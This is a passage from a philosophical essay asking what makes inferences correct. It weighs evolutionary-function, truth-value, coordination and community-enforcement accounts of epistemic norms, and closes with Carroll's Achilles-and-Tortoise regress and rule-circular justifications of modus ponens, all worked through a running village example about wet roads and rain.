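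Simion's *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* gives a version with three conditions for having a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they pumped blood in the past, because this benefited the animals that had them, and because the benefit helps to explain why animals still have hearts. This function sets a norm for hearts, which work properly when they work in a way that reliably pumps blood under normal conditions. For a person, that means beating about 40 to 100 times a minute. Similarly, our ancestors used their capacities for forming beliefs to learn where food and predators were, which is part of why we have those capacities. Simion takes their main function to be producing knowledge, not just true belief. She also allows that they can work properly and still produce a false belief, just as a heart that works properly can fail to circulate blood after an injury.

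Millikan later used this idea against Kripke's sceptic, in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly chasing a passing female has to set the angle of his turn by how fast her image crosses his eye. A sceptic can invent a strange rule that fits every chase so far and differs from this ordinary rule only at a speed no hoverfly has yet met. But earlier males caught females because they turned as the ordinary rule requires, and the strange rule's exception played no part in their success. The hoverfly's purpose is therefore to follow the ordinary rule, even if he is clumsy and seldom does.

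Millikan's appeal to evolved functions answers the sceptic better than an appeal to dispositions, because it allows for mistakes without appealing to a community. It also relies on some explanations being better than others, which the sceptic may question, though that doubt would apply to biology as much as to rules. Addition is a harder case, since none of our ancestors owed their survival to adding enormous numbers. Millikan holds that new purposes can get functions from the older capacities that produce them, but the details are much less clear than for hoverflies.

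Papineau accepts that natural selection gave beliefs the function of tracking the truth, and he uses this to explain what beliefs are about. But he denies that it shows how anyone ought to think. He remarks that selection may have shaped his knuckles for hitting people, but this wouldn't mean he ought to hit anyone. Simion similarly concedes that the practices of the mafia may have functions, and hence norms, that have no force outside the mafia.

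The knuckles example is a good objection to deriving instructions from biology, but it doesn't count against every use of function. A function can support an evaluation without implying what anyone should do. We can judge that a knuckle is bad for hitting, for example, and still hope that nobody hits with it. The dispute about reasoning concerns an evaluation, namely whether an inference is correct.

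### Survival and truth

Natural selection favours traits that help creatures survive and reproduce, and false beliefs might sometimes do that better than true ones. Suppose that 5 rustles in 100 come from a predator. An animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying put beside a predator. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100 units and one that never runs loses 500. If the animal that always runs does so because it believes each time that a predator is there, selection has favoured a belief that is false 95 times out of 100.

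But the animal doesn't need the false belief. If it correctly estimates a 5 in 100 chance of a predator, and estimates the possible losses correctly too, it expects to lose 5 units by staying and 1 by running, so it still runs. The accurate estimate also helps with other decisions, such as whether to come back to this spot to feed, which an animal convinced that predators were everywhere would get wrong. Accurate estimates take more time and brainpower, though, so a simple creature that uses a signal for only one purpose may well do better with a quick, simple alarm that is often false. Selection for truth is more plausible where a creature uses the same belief in many different decisions, as people do with most of what they infer.

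Human beings may have useful illusions too. Simion discusses a suggestion from the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown that people do best if they think they are slightly cleverer and better looking than they are and are too optimistic about the future. She thinks that such cases attract attention because they are exceptions, and that people are mostly very reliable. She admits that this is an armchair guess and that the question needs empirical research.

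Psychologists have found in experiments that people often violate elementary logic and probability theory. Papineau accepts that people often reason this badly. He thinks that they usually form beliefs by quick and rough methods that served our ancestors well enough, but that they can deliberately use better methods when it matters, which is how they were able to reach the moon. If he is right, biological function supports truth as the aim of reasoning in general but does little to show that any particular habit is correct. The village's quick inference from a wet road could be a rough method that survived natural selection because it worked well enough.

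### The value people place on truth

Papineau's own view is that the norms of judgement come from the value people place on truth. This doesn't require selection to have favoured truth. He expects deduction, induction and careful observation to be among the reliable ways of reaching truth. The philosopher W. V. Quine had expressed a similar idea when he called the theory of good reasoning a branch of engineering.

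Papineau holds that anyone who values truth ought to judge that 1,000 + 2 is 1,002, because that judgment is true. He rejects appeals to what a person is disposed to say, or to the community, since either may be systematically mistaken. He argues that people who think norms come before truth can in the end only call norms primitive. His own answer depends on explaining truth without norms, and for that he relies on disputed theories of content.

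People want their beliefs to be true, but they also want beliefs that matter to them and don't take too much effort to get. Papineau imagines a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. We would think he had wasted the month, but we wouldn't deny that he knows how many blades there are. We use words like "knowledge" and "justified" to grade a method only by how reliably it yields truth, and people seem to use "correct" the same way when they apply it to inferences. A villager who only wants to choose his shoes may be sensible to use a crude method, but that doesn't make the method's conclusions any better supported.

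The "ought" in this account is weaker than Papineau first assumed. He had thought that if you want something, and a certain act is necessary for it, then you ought to do the act. The philosopher John Broome persuaded him that it follows only that you ought, if you want the thing, to do the act. Broome's analogy was that a married man necessarily has a wife, but from the fact that John is married we can't conclude that John necessarily has a wife, because he might have stayed single. So an account like Papineau's can explain how the villagers ought to reason if they want the truth, but it can't establish that they ought to want it.

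### What a thinker must rely on

The researcher Jessica Taylor argues that some standards bind thinkers because of the claims they make. She claims that every statement about what is relies, openly or not, on at least one claim about what ought to be. Her argument concerns what people have to accept to trust their own beliefs, and she isn't trying to derive values from facts.

If you ask yourself why you believe there is a plate on the desk, you will probably answer that you can see it and that your eyes are working well. In saying so, you assign your eyes the job of informing you about nearby objects and judge that they are doing it. If you doubt your eyes, you can check them against your memory, but then you rely on your memory to do its job. The same goes for things you do deliberately. You can't claim to know that a proof is sound because you checked it unless you expected yourself to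 check it properly. Taylor concludes that you must either accept that you ought to check properly or give up the claim to know.

She supports one step with probabilities. Let X be the proposition that it rained, and R the event of your senses reporting that it rained. Suppose you think your senses would report rain whether or not it had rained, so that P(R | X) = P(R | not X) = 1. Then P(R) = 1 as well, and Bayes's theorem gives

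P(X | R) = P(R | X) P(X) / P(R) = P(X).

If you think a source would have reported rain whether or not it rained, its report can't coherently change the probability you give to rain. If that probability was 0.5 before the report, it must still be 0.5 afterwards. Likewise, a villager who thinks his neighbours would praise "it rained" in any weather can't coherently become more confident that it rained because they praise him for saying so.

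One of Taylor's critics offered as a counterexample a theorem prover, a program that derives theorems from the usual axioms for whole numbers. It produces truths about numbers without accepting that anything ought to be so. Taylor replied that such a program can't ask where its axioms came from, and her argument is about thinkers who can ask such questions. She added that treating the program's output as claims already gives it a task, which it could fail because of a faulty chip. And a mathematician who believes a theorem because the program derived it has to rely on standards for building and using the program correctly.

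Another critic pointed out that cats navigate around furniture without thinking about what their eyes are for, and that most people rarely examine the sources of their beliefs either. Taylor's restriction to reflective thinkers answers the point about cats, but it narrows her thesis considerably. The critic also doubted whether her "oughts" are really oughts. When Taylor says that a thinker holds that she ought to do something, she means roughly that the thinker is set to bring it about, as a thermostat is set to a temperature, so this kind of "ought" is a fact about the thinker's own aims.

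Even so, the argument limits what the indifferent villager can say. He doesn't have to care about last night's weather. But if he claims that it rained and that he has good reason to think so, he can't add that it doesn't matter whether his way of telling has anything to do with rain.

### From an aim to a norm

The accuracy argument shows in detail how an aim can produce a norm of reasoning. It concerns credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim believed is true, or to 0 if it is false. One can measure the total error of a set of credences by squaring each one's distance from 1 or 0 and adding the squares.

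Suppose a villager has a credence of 0.6 that it rained and 0.6 that it did not, while her neighbour has a credence of 0.5 in each.

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Total error if p is true | Total error if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The villager's credences are less accurate than her neighbour's whatever the weather was. She can work this out without checking the weather, and it remains true even if everyone in the village approves of her credences.

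The result is general. Let her credences be x in p and y in not-p, and let d = (x + y − 1)/2, which is half the amount by which they exceed a sum of 1. If p is true, her error is (1 − x)² + y². If she lowers both credences by d, her error becomes

(1 − x + d)² + (y − d)² = (1 − x)² + y² + 2d(1 − x − y) + 2d².

Since 1 − x − y = −2d, the new error is smaller than the old one by 2d². The result is the same if p is false. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, d is 0.1 and the error falls by 0.02, as in the table. If her credences add up to less than 1, d is negative and she should raise them. Only credences that add up to exactly 1 cannot be improved in this way. Bruno de Finetti proved a much more general theorem of this kind, and James Joyce, an American philosopher, argued in 1998 that accuracy therefore gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability.

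Besides the arithmetic, the argument assumes that one shouldn't hold credences when others would be more accurate in every case, and that squared error is a good measure of accuracy. If we add up the distances without squaring them, the villager and her neighbour both score exactly 1 whatever the weather, and the argument fails. A defender of the approval account might therefore say that the conclusion depends on the community's choice of measure.

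One reason to prefer squared distances, however, doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Suppose someone's evidence makes rain 60 per cent likely, and let c be her credence in rain. With plain distances her expected error is 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c, or 0.6 − 0.2c. This is lowest when c is 1, so she would do best by that measure to be certain of rain, even though her evidence leaves it quite doubtful. With squared distances her expected error is 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c², which is lowest when c is 0.6, the probability her evidence supports. Plain distance is therefore a poor way to measure how well someone's credences fit the facts.

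Squared error also provides a way to grade invalid inferences under the truth account. On the 50 wet mornings it rained 20 times. A villager who is certain of rain whenever the road is wet has an average squared error of 30/50, or 0.60. Certainty that it didn't rain has an error of 0.40, and a credence of 0.4 in rain has an error of (20 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16)/50, or 0.24, the lowest possible for any fixed credence. If the dew stopped, certainty of rain would have an error of 0, though the inference would still be invalid in form.

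### People who do not care about the truth

In 2003, Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection to accounts like Papineau's. If good reasoning is a means to something the reasoner wants, then people who don't want the truth about some matter should have no reason to believe it. But suppose you are looking forward to a film and don't want to know how it ends, and you overhear two people say that the butler did it. You now have excellent reason to believe that he did, even though you wanted to stay ignorant.

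Papineau describes an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer in order to stay cheerful, and a youth who seeks out flattering evidence because confident people do better. He thinks neither is doing anything wrong, and many readers will agree. But both are choosing which evidence to look for. Papineau points out that they don't disregard evidence they already have, and he doubts that people can deliberately disregard such evidence. The filmgoer already has the evidence, so she is a harder case for him.

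Hilary Kornblith would say that everyone has a reason to want true beliefs, because true beliefs help people satisfy their other desires. Papineau agrees about beliefs that guide action, but the elderly man can't act on the truth about cancer, and the filmgoer can't act on the truth about the film. Simion adds that a means is only as worthwhile as the end it serves. If truth matters only because it helps people get what they want, a heavy drinker's true belief about where to find the next bottle has little value.

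*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* offers a better reply. It distinguishes norms that bind a person, by giving her an obligation, from norms that merely apply to her, so that it makes sense to judge her conduct by them. Suppose Jeff is playing blackjack and wants to lose money. He has 11 against the dealer's 6 and doubles his bet, which is the right play for anyone who wants to win. Jeff had no obligation to make that bet, and it works against his goal, but it is still a good bet. Similarly, the filmgoer's belief can be justified, and refusing to believe what she heard would be unjustified, even though she has no duty to care about the ending.

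The distinction between a norm applying to people and binding them also answers Harvey Siegel's argument that some norms of belief must hold regardless of anyone's goals. Suppose a smoker who wants better health ought to quit only if he is justified in believing that quitting will help. If the norm that justifies this belief is also only a means to an end, he must be justified in believing that the norm serves that end, which requires a further norm, and so on without limit. But the regress starts only if a norm has to bind people before their beliefs can be justified. If the norm only has to apply to them, the smoker can have a justified belief without first endorsing an endless series of norms.

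Kelly could object that what the filmgoer overheard seems to be a reason *for her*, and not only a basis for rating her belief as good. The proposals of Williams and Shah answer this objection better than Papineau's, because they connect the standard to believing rather than wanting. Once she asks herself whether the butler did it, only evidence about the butler can settle the question, however much she wishes she hadn't overheard any.

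We still need to explain why people mind when others reason badly about things those others don't care about. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* attributes this to our interest in other people's beliefs, since we depend on what they tell us and on what they do. Our annoyance varies with that interest. If someone on the other side of the world ignores the evidence, decides that alien spacecraft visit the earth and never tells anyone, most of us will just think her odd. We would react much more strongly if we learned that she had tortured a stray cat, though that affects us no more than her belief does. And we mind a great deal when a government goes to war on a badly supported belief about another country's weapons.

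## Accounts on which communities enforce rules for the sake of truth

If people mind bad reasoning because they depend on what others believe and say, that dependence may also explain why communities have norms of reasoning. According to the coordination account, which is based on this idea, people praise and criticize each other's reasoning so that they can share true beliefs.

### Why people call each other irrational

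In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks what we would lose if words like "irrational" disappeared. He assumes that people want true beliefs and don't want rational ones for their own sake, so calling beliefs irrational must somehow help people get true ones.

Many people call some reliable ways of forming beliefs irrational, even though we may use the word to discourage unreliable ones. One example is Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who is a clairvoyant with very accurate visions and no idea that he has this power. In an example of Boghossian's, Rami looks at an elementary axiom of mathematics and immediately infers Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. His inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, yet many people would call it irrational. By contrast, Frege reasoned about sets by a rule that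 Bertrand Russell later showed to be contradictory, and many people would still say that his conclusions were rational at the time.

Dogramaci's solution begins with the idea that we criticise people's rules for forming beliefs. Suppose a gambler believes that his bad luck must be about to turn. If he gives up this belief today but forms it again after tomorrow's losses, he hasn't answered his critics, because they object to the rule that produced it. People generally criticise rules that they don't follow themselves, and those they criticise tend to change their rules because being criticised is unpleasant. As everyone does this to everyone else, the community moves towards a single set of rules.

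Dogramaci thinks argument alone couldn't achieve this. Evidence can persuade a friend that a newspaper is unreliable. But if she demands far too much evidence before believing anything, more evidence won't change that, though social pressure might. Dogramaci also cites research suggesting that people notice biases in others' reasoning but miss their own, so it helps to have other people criticise their reasoning.

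Once people share rules, a hearer can trust that a speaker drew the conclusion the hearer would have drawn from the same evidence. The speaker becomes the hearer's "epistemic surrogate", who looks at things she can't see and works through inferences she has no time for. She could trust Norman too, but only after someone had checked many of his visions against the facts. Dogramaci thinks sharing rules takes much less effort than checking everyone this way, and that this is why people criticise Norman even though he is accurate.

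A defender of the truth account can reply that "irrational" often describes the person rather than the inference. Rami's inference would then be correct, though he had no good reason to be confident in it, and Frege's would be incorrect but blameless. This reply is plausible, but unlike Dogramaci's account, it doesn't explain why people bother to criticise Rami.

### Trusting a neighbour's conclusion

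Suppose the villagers now infer "it did not rain" from a dry road and conclude nothing from a wet one. Marta is in bed with a broken leg. When the baker tells her it didn't rain, she can believe him without asking about the road, because she knows how he reached his conclusion. Over the 100 mornings, he tells her this 50 times and is right every time.

The milkman instead concludes every morning that it didn't rain, because he has noticed that it seldom does. He is right on 80 mornings out of 100, but Marta learns nothing from his report, since he would have said the same in any weather. If she hears both men through the wall and can't tell their voices apart, she hears "it did not rain" 150 times, and 130 of these reports (about 87 per cent) are true. To do better, she would have to ask each time what the speaker had seen and draw the conclusion herself, so listening to him would save her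 no reasoning.

Dogramaci accepts that the two men don't strictly need the same rule. Marta could trust the milkman as well if he consulted an accurate rain gauge and she knew that it worked. A hearer needs only a good reason to think that the speaker is probably right, and sharing rules is an easy way to provide one.

Passing on conclusions without the evidence can be risky, even among people who share reliable rules. In Dogramaci's example, early polls show Hillary Clinton ahead for a party's nomination, which supports the conclusion that a woman will win. Later polls show Barack Obama ahead, which supports the conclusion that a black candidate will win. Someone who remembered only the two conclusions might expect the party to nominate a black woman, which the polls as a whole never supported.

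### When the shared rule is unreliable

Before the reform, everyone in the village inferred rain from a wet road. When the baker told Marta that it had rained, she again knew how he had reached his conclusion. The shared rule let her infer correctly that the road was wet on all 50 mornings when he said this, but it did not make him reliable, because it had not rained on 30 of them.

Dogramaci's explanation requires that criticism lead people to share rules, and that sharing rules lead a speaker to conclude what the hearer would have concluded. Both can happen in a village whose rule is bad. The explanation also requires that the hearer's own conclusion probably be true, which neither criticism nor agreement can guarantee. Dogramaci assumes that we each rationally believe our own rules to be reliable, because otherwise we would have to be sceptics about nearly everything. But the villagers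 believe in their rule too, and although his account explains why they trust each other, whether they are right to do so depends on how often there is dew.

Agreement is enough for some purposes. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. If rules of inference were like this, the coordination account would hardly differ from the approval account. But Marta wants to know whether it rained, and she can't learn that just by agreeing with the baker.

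### Norms that hold whatever a person wants

Someone who knows why her community has rules of reasoning may still wonder why she should follow them when she would be better off breaking them. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard give the example of Alexei, who has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that if he believed it, he would treat her coldly and lose her, so he convinces himself that she is faithful.

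Like Kelly's filmgoer, Alexei is a problem for the view that rules of reasoning are only means to each person's own ends. That view would also create a practical problem for Marta, who would have to find out whether the baker had anything to gain from believing that it was dry before she could believe him.

Hannon and Woodard therefore look to what the community needs instead of what each member wants. Everyone relies on other people's reports, and everyone is sometimes tempted to believe what is easy or pleasant. A community deals with this by holding its members to the same norms whatever their goals, and by giving less credit to those who break them. In their slogan, "epistemic norms are in force because they are enforced", they mean that others can properly hold a person to account. Alexei is still accountable if he says he doesn't care about the truth, because his neighbours' need for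 reliable informants doesn't depend on what he cares about.

The norms may even work better if people don't think of them as useful. Hannon and Woodard take this idea from Bernard Williams, who argued that people have to value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake if others are to rely on them. A baker who cared about accuracy only to protect his reputation could be careless whenever nobody was likely to check, while one who thinks carelessness is wrong will look at the road properly every morning.

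On this view, Hannon and Woodard have to deny that someone who ought to believe something always has a reason to believe it. They imagine an uncle who bases his political opinions on gut feelings and whose goals give him no reason to do otherwise. They would still say that he ought to reason better, which many philosophers find hard to accept. But the blackjack player who wanted to lose was in a similar position, since his bet was good though he had no obligation to make it. Hannon and Woodard also explain why other people apply the standard so insistently.

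They also say that it is misguided to ask whether a community's norms are the true ones, and that we should judge norms, like tools, by their usefulness. But the purpose of these tools is to make testimony reliable. The old village's norm about wet roads was in force because the villagers enforced it, but it served that purpose badly.

### The prover and the sceptic

Reliable testimony doesn't seem to require anything as strict as deduction. Marta would do well enough with neighbours who were right 99 times out of 100, but a valid form allows no exceptions. Dutilh Novaes (2015) traces this strictness to debate in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*. She reconstructs a deductive proof as a dialogue between two imaginary people, a prover who wants to establish a conclusion and a sceptic who wants to stop him. The prover asks the sceptic to grant some premises, then makes further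 statements that he presents as following from them. The sceptic can grant premises, offer counterexamples and ask for clarification.

Suppose the prover argues that if it rained the road is wet, that the road is wet, and that therefore it rained. The sceptic can defeat this argument by pointing out that dew could have wet the road. If he uses the same conditional to argue from "it rained" to "the road is wet", she has no counterexample, whatever else she knows. A prover who takes only steps of this kind has a winning strategy, so a determined opponent gives him a reason to insist on validity. With a friendlier audience, he might settle for steps that are usually right.

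Validity isn't enough because the sceptic can also ask for clarification. If the prover went straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, as Rami does, she could find no counterexample, but she wouldn't understand why the theorem is true. She can make him break the argument into steps she can follow. Here the two cooperate, although they want different results.

Granting premises for the sake of argument also separates reasoning from belief, which people seem to find difficult without training. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, describes the psychologist Alexander Luria's experiments with unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan in the 1930s. Luria told one man that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man protested that he could not say because he had never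 seen them.

Brandom argues in *The Pragmatist Roots and Some Expressivist Extensions*, a commentary on the book, that reasoning needs both roles. He borrows an example from Huw Price, in which someone sets off for the kitchen to find Fred. When told that Fred is in the garden, the person agrees but keeps walking towards the kitchen. Unless people can treat one claim as a reason against another, they learn nothing useful from being told things.

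Most proofs today are written texts, with no sceptic present. Dutilh Novaes replies that mathematicians have built the sceptic's role into the method, so that a writer looks for counterexamples to her own steps. Her historical evidence comes from work by Reviel Netz and Geoffrey Lloyd on how public debate influenced Greek mathematics. A reader of the *precis* objected that the origins of proof don't determine what proof is now. Dutilh Novaes answered that origins influence a thing's nature, and that a proof both is and is not a dialogue.

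The reader's objection matters less here, because a sceptic's agreement doesn't make a step valid even in a real debate. If she is tired and doesn't challenge the inference from a wet road to rain, the inference still has a counterexample. Debate may explain why people came to demand truth-preservation, but debaters don't decide which steps preserve truth.

### Trading true beliefs for false ones

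A community might sometimes have more true beliefs overall if its members held a few false ones. In *The true, the good and the justified*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, Gélineau (2025) uses this possibility to argue against accounts that base norms of reasoning on their usefulness to communities.

In one of his examples, a drug company is trying to cure an autoimmune disorder. Richer companies with more renowned scientists have already failed, so its researchers have strong evidence that they will fail too. But they are more likely to succeed if they are confident, so the company's aim seems to require them to play down the evidence. One could reply that the company's standards differ from those of everyday reasoning, which serve the wider community's need for reliable testimony.

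Gélineau's next case concerns that need itself. Shared beliefs about the cosmos hold a community together, although nobody formed them by a reliable method. If people examined these beliefs properly, they would abandon them, and many of the best informants would then leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members exchange 1,000 reports a year, of which 950 are true if they keep the beliefs and only 700 if they give them up. A few false beliefs then add 250 true reports a year. If members ought to believe whatever makes testimony most reliable, they ought to keep these beliefs. Gélineau says, surely rightly, that the beliefs would still be unjustified.

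One could reply that enforcement works only if people don't make exceptions whenever it would be useful, since hearers would otherwise have to check every belief. Gélineau answers that nobody in his example is making an exception, because the community's own standards prescribe the cosmology and its members are following them.

A better reply separates the reason for having a practice from the standard for judging what people do within it. A town may employ a surveyor because accurate maps attract trade. If a flattering map would attract more trade one year, the town has a reason to want it, but the map is still wrong. Similarly, a community may enforce norms of reasoning because shared truth is useful, but an inference that leads to a false cosmology doesn't become correct because it stops good informants from leaving.

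Hannon and Woodard can't give this reply so easily, because they judge norms by their usefulness. They could consider only how reliable a norm makes the beliefs people form by following it, and ignore its effects on who leaves the community. But then truth would override usefulness wherever the two conflicted.

Another of Gélineau's cases supports putting truth first. A creationist schoolteacher who knows the evidence for evolution teaches evolution accurately and keeps his own opinion to himself. His pupils learn the truth, so the community gets what it needs from him, but he still believes something his evidence counts against.

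### What approval can settle

If, on the coordination account, communities enforce rules for the sake of truth, then their approval establishes norms of reasoning through teaching and enforcement. Approval is also evidence that an inference is correct, as long as the people who approve of it follow reliable rules. But truth makes the inference correct, because enforcing a rule that mostly leads people to false conclusions would defeat the purpose of enforcement.

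Dogramaci would let approval settle something more. He thinks that many different sets of rules would be equally reliable, so that it is partly a matter of convention which ones a community calls rational. Dogramaci (2013), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, develops this idea for deduction. DeWitt, in *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, explains it with Peirce's Law, where the arrow means "if … then":

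((P → Q) → P) → P

In standard logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If P is true, the whole formula is true because its second part is P. If P is false, then P → Q is true, so (P → Q) → P is false, and the whole formula is again true. The law therefore holds whatever P and Q are.

A mathematician who asserted Peirce's Law as a basic rule, without proof, would never say anything false by doing so, but colleagues who didn't share the rule would have to stop and check. She would slow them down, and they would call her irrational. If they had all started with her rule, nobody would need to check. Dogramaci concludes that the choice of rules is arbitrary as far as the rules themselves are concerned, though he grants that human psychology may make some sets easier to share. DeWitt rejects the premise that so many sets would serve equally well.

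Even if Dogramaci is right, the community's choice is limited. Every set of deductive rules he considers contains only valid rules, and none includes the rule the villagers used to infer rain from a wet road.

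## Whether explicit rules can be the foundation of correct inference

Dogramaci's communities choose among sets of valid rules, and a community that had made its choice could write the rules down. They would then be explicit rules, which people state in words or symbols, as opposed to norms that exist only in how people act and correct each other. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows why a list of rules can't by itself make an inference correct. If it could, the community's approval would matter only when it adopted the list, and after that anyone could check an inference against the list.

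### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue of 1895, has the Tortoise take a small piece of reasoning from Euclid's geometry. In slightly simplified wording, it goes:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who might not accept Z. The first agrees that Z must be true if A and B are, but doubts A and B. The second accepts A and B but doubts that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him by logic to accept Z.

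Achilles asks him to accept the statement that this reader doubts:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to accept C, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook. Achilles tells him that he must now accept Z. When the Tortoise asks why, Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, and that he might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles writes it down too:

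(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D and asks what would happen if he still refused to accept Z. Achilles says that Logic would take him by the throat and force him to accept it. "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," the Tortoise replies, and Achilles enters E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding steps, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one so far, with several million to come.

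The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles asks him to accept, but each one becomes another premise, and he still has to infer Z from the premises. If A and B were not enough without C, then A, B and C are not enough without D. Achilles went wrong when he conceded that the reader needed C. The original argument was already valid, since A and B can't both be true while Z is false, and C is only the statement that it is valid.

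The dialogue therefore does not undermine the idea of validity. If the Tortoise's premises are true, so is Z, whether or not he accepts it. He fails to draw the conclusion, and drawing a conclusion is an act, not a further belief. The philosopher Peter Winch drew this lesson from the dialogue, writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). Philosophers took some time to see that the dialogue was important. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing it, note that it received no replies in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

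### Rules for applying rules

The villagers might try to avoid the Tortoise's trick by treating what they post on the door as an instruction instead of a premise: "From 'if p then q' and p, infer q." But people can apply an instruction wrongly. Suppose someone reasons, "If Ann is at the bank, she is near a cash machine. Ann is at the bank. So she is near a cash machine." If the second premise is about the river bank where Ann is fishing, the words fit the instruction but the inference is a mistake. The villagers could add that two sentences count as the same p only if they mean the same. Someone would then have to judge whether "the road is wet" means the same when one speaker means a puddle by the bridge and another means the whole road. A further rule about sameness of meaning would also have to be applied.

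Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) has a simple example of this regress. A builder's assistant has a table that pairs written signs with pictures of building stones, and he has learned to read straight across. Someone could add a diagram with horizontal arrows to show how to read the table, but a different diagram could show a diagonal reading, and further rules could be added to explain the arrows. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" grew out of the same part of the book.

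The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars found a similar regress in learning to speak. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he considered the view that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" is itself a sentence, so a child must understand the language it is stated in before she can obey it. To learn that language, she would first have to obey its rules, which would be stated in yet another language. Since children do learn to talk, the view must be wrong. Sellars's solution was that behaviour can follow a pattern, and occur because of that pattern, without anyone having the pattern in mind. For example, bees dance as they do because natural selection favoured bees whose movements fitted the whole dance.

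Quine used the same kind of argument against the idea that people make logic true by adopting conventions. There are infinitely many logical truths, so no community could adopt them one at a time. It would have to adopt general conventions, such as "every statement of this form is true". To apply such a convention to a particular statement, someone has to reason that every statement of this form is true, that this one has the form, and that it is therefore true, which already uses logic. Fox (2010), in *Quine's Master Argument*, dates the argument to 1935 and considers it decisive on several issues. It does seem decisive against the idea that the list on the church door could create logic, because nobody could draw a conclusion from the list without reasoning from it.

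### What practice leaves open

Brandom concludes from the regress of rules that explicit rules rest on norms implicit in practice. At some point people have to infer "the road is wet" from "it rained" without consulting a rule, and treat anyone who won't as mistaken. This much seems right, and it may also seem to support the approval account, since correcting people is a way of approving and disapproving.

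But the regress shows only that people need some practice of inferring without explicit rules, and very different practices would end it. Imagine two villages that have never written down a rule. People in one infer from rain that the road is wet, and people in the other infer from a wet road that it has rained. Both groups infer without hesitation and correct their children, so neither faces a regress. If ending the regress were enough to make an inference correct, both would be reasoning correctly. Similarly, nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from a manual alone, because following the manual takes skill, but it doesn't follow that cyclists stay upright because other people approve of how they ride.

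Brandom himself allows that an established inference can be a bad one. He discusses Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. People who used the word were willing to infer that a German was a Boche and that a Boche was cruel, though probably few of them ever stated these rules. In a passage quoted in Boghossian and Williamson's paper *Blind Reasoning*, Brandom says we should ask whether people *ought* to endorse the inference such a concept involves, not whether they already do. Once they state the inference openly, they can see that it is indefensible.

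### Proving that modus ponens preserves truth

If a practice can be bad, people may want a proof that theirs is good. For modus ponens the proof looks easy. Logicians usually define "if p then q" by a truth table, which lists its truth or falsity in every case:

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the truth table for "if p then q", p and "if p then q" are both true only in the top row, where q is also true. So modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

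Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, points out that the proof of modus ponens itself uses modus ponens. Its premises are that q is true if p and "if p then q" are both true, and that they are both true. Its conclusion, that q is true, follows by modus ponens. Boghossian calls such a proof rule-circular, because it uses the rule it is meant to support. A grossly circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. Gross circularity is worse because it would let anyone "prove" anything, whereas a rule may fail to support itself even if one is allowed to use it.

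The alternatives to a circular proof are not promising. Some philosophers say that we simply see that modus ponens is valid, but Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what this kind of seeing is. Others say that we can't imagine a counterexample, but he thinks that "imagining" here just means a short piece of reasoning. Quine suggested choosing a logic as scientists choose a theory, by how well the whole package predicts what we observe. But comparing packages already requires deduction, because we have to reason that the best package is the one that predicts such-and-such, that this package does, and that it is therefore the best. Nor can we comfortably say that modus ponens has no justification, because we would have reached that conclusion by deduction.

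Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is in the same difficulty as induction. Few philosophers would accept "induction has usually worked, so it will usually work" as a defence of induction, because it is an inductive argument. Susan Haack then gave a parallel defence of an invalid deductive rule, which she called "modus morons": from q and "if p then q", infer p. This is the form of the villagers' inference from a wet road to rain. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of her book of that name, sets out the defence step by step. Put in terms of the village, it goes:

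1. Suppose that "the road is wet" and "if it rained, the road is wet" are both true.
2. Then if "the road is wet" is true, "if it rained, the road is wet" is true.
3. By the truth table, if "it rained" is true, then if "the road is wet" is true, "if it rained, the road is wet" is true.
4. Therefore "it rained" is true.

Steps 2 and 3 are fine. Step 3 says that if "it rained" is true, then step 2 holds. Step 4 uses modus morons to infer from steps 2 and 3 that "it rained" is true. A critic will object that modus morons is invalid, but a villager can reply that the defence of modus ponens also assumed the rule it was defending. As Haack says, these defences don't discriminate between good rules and bad ones.

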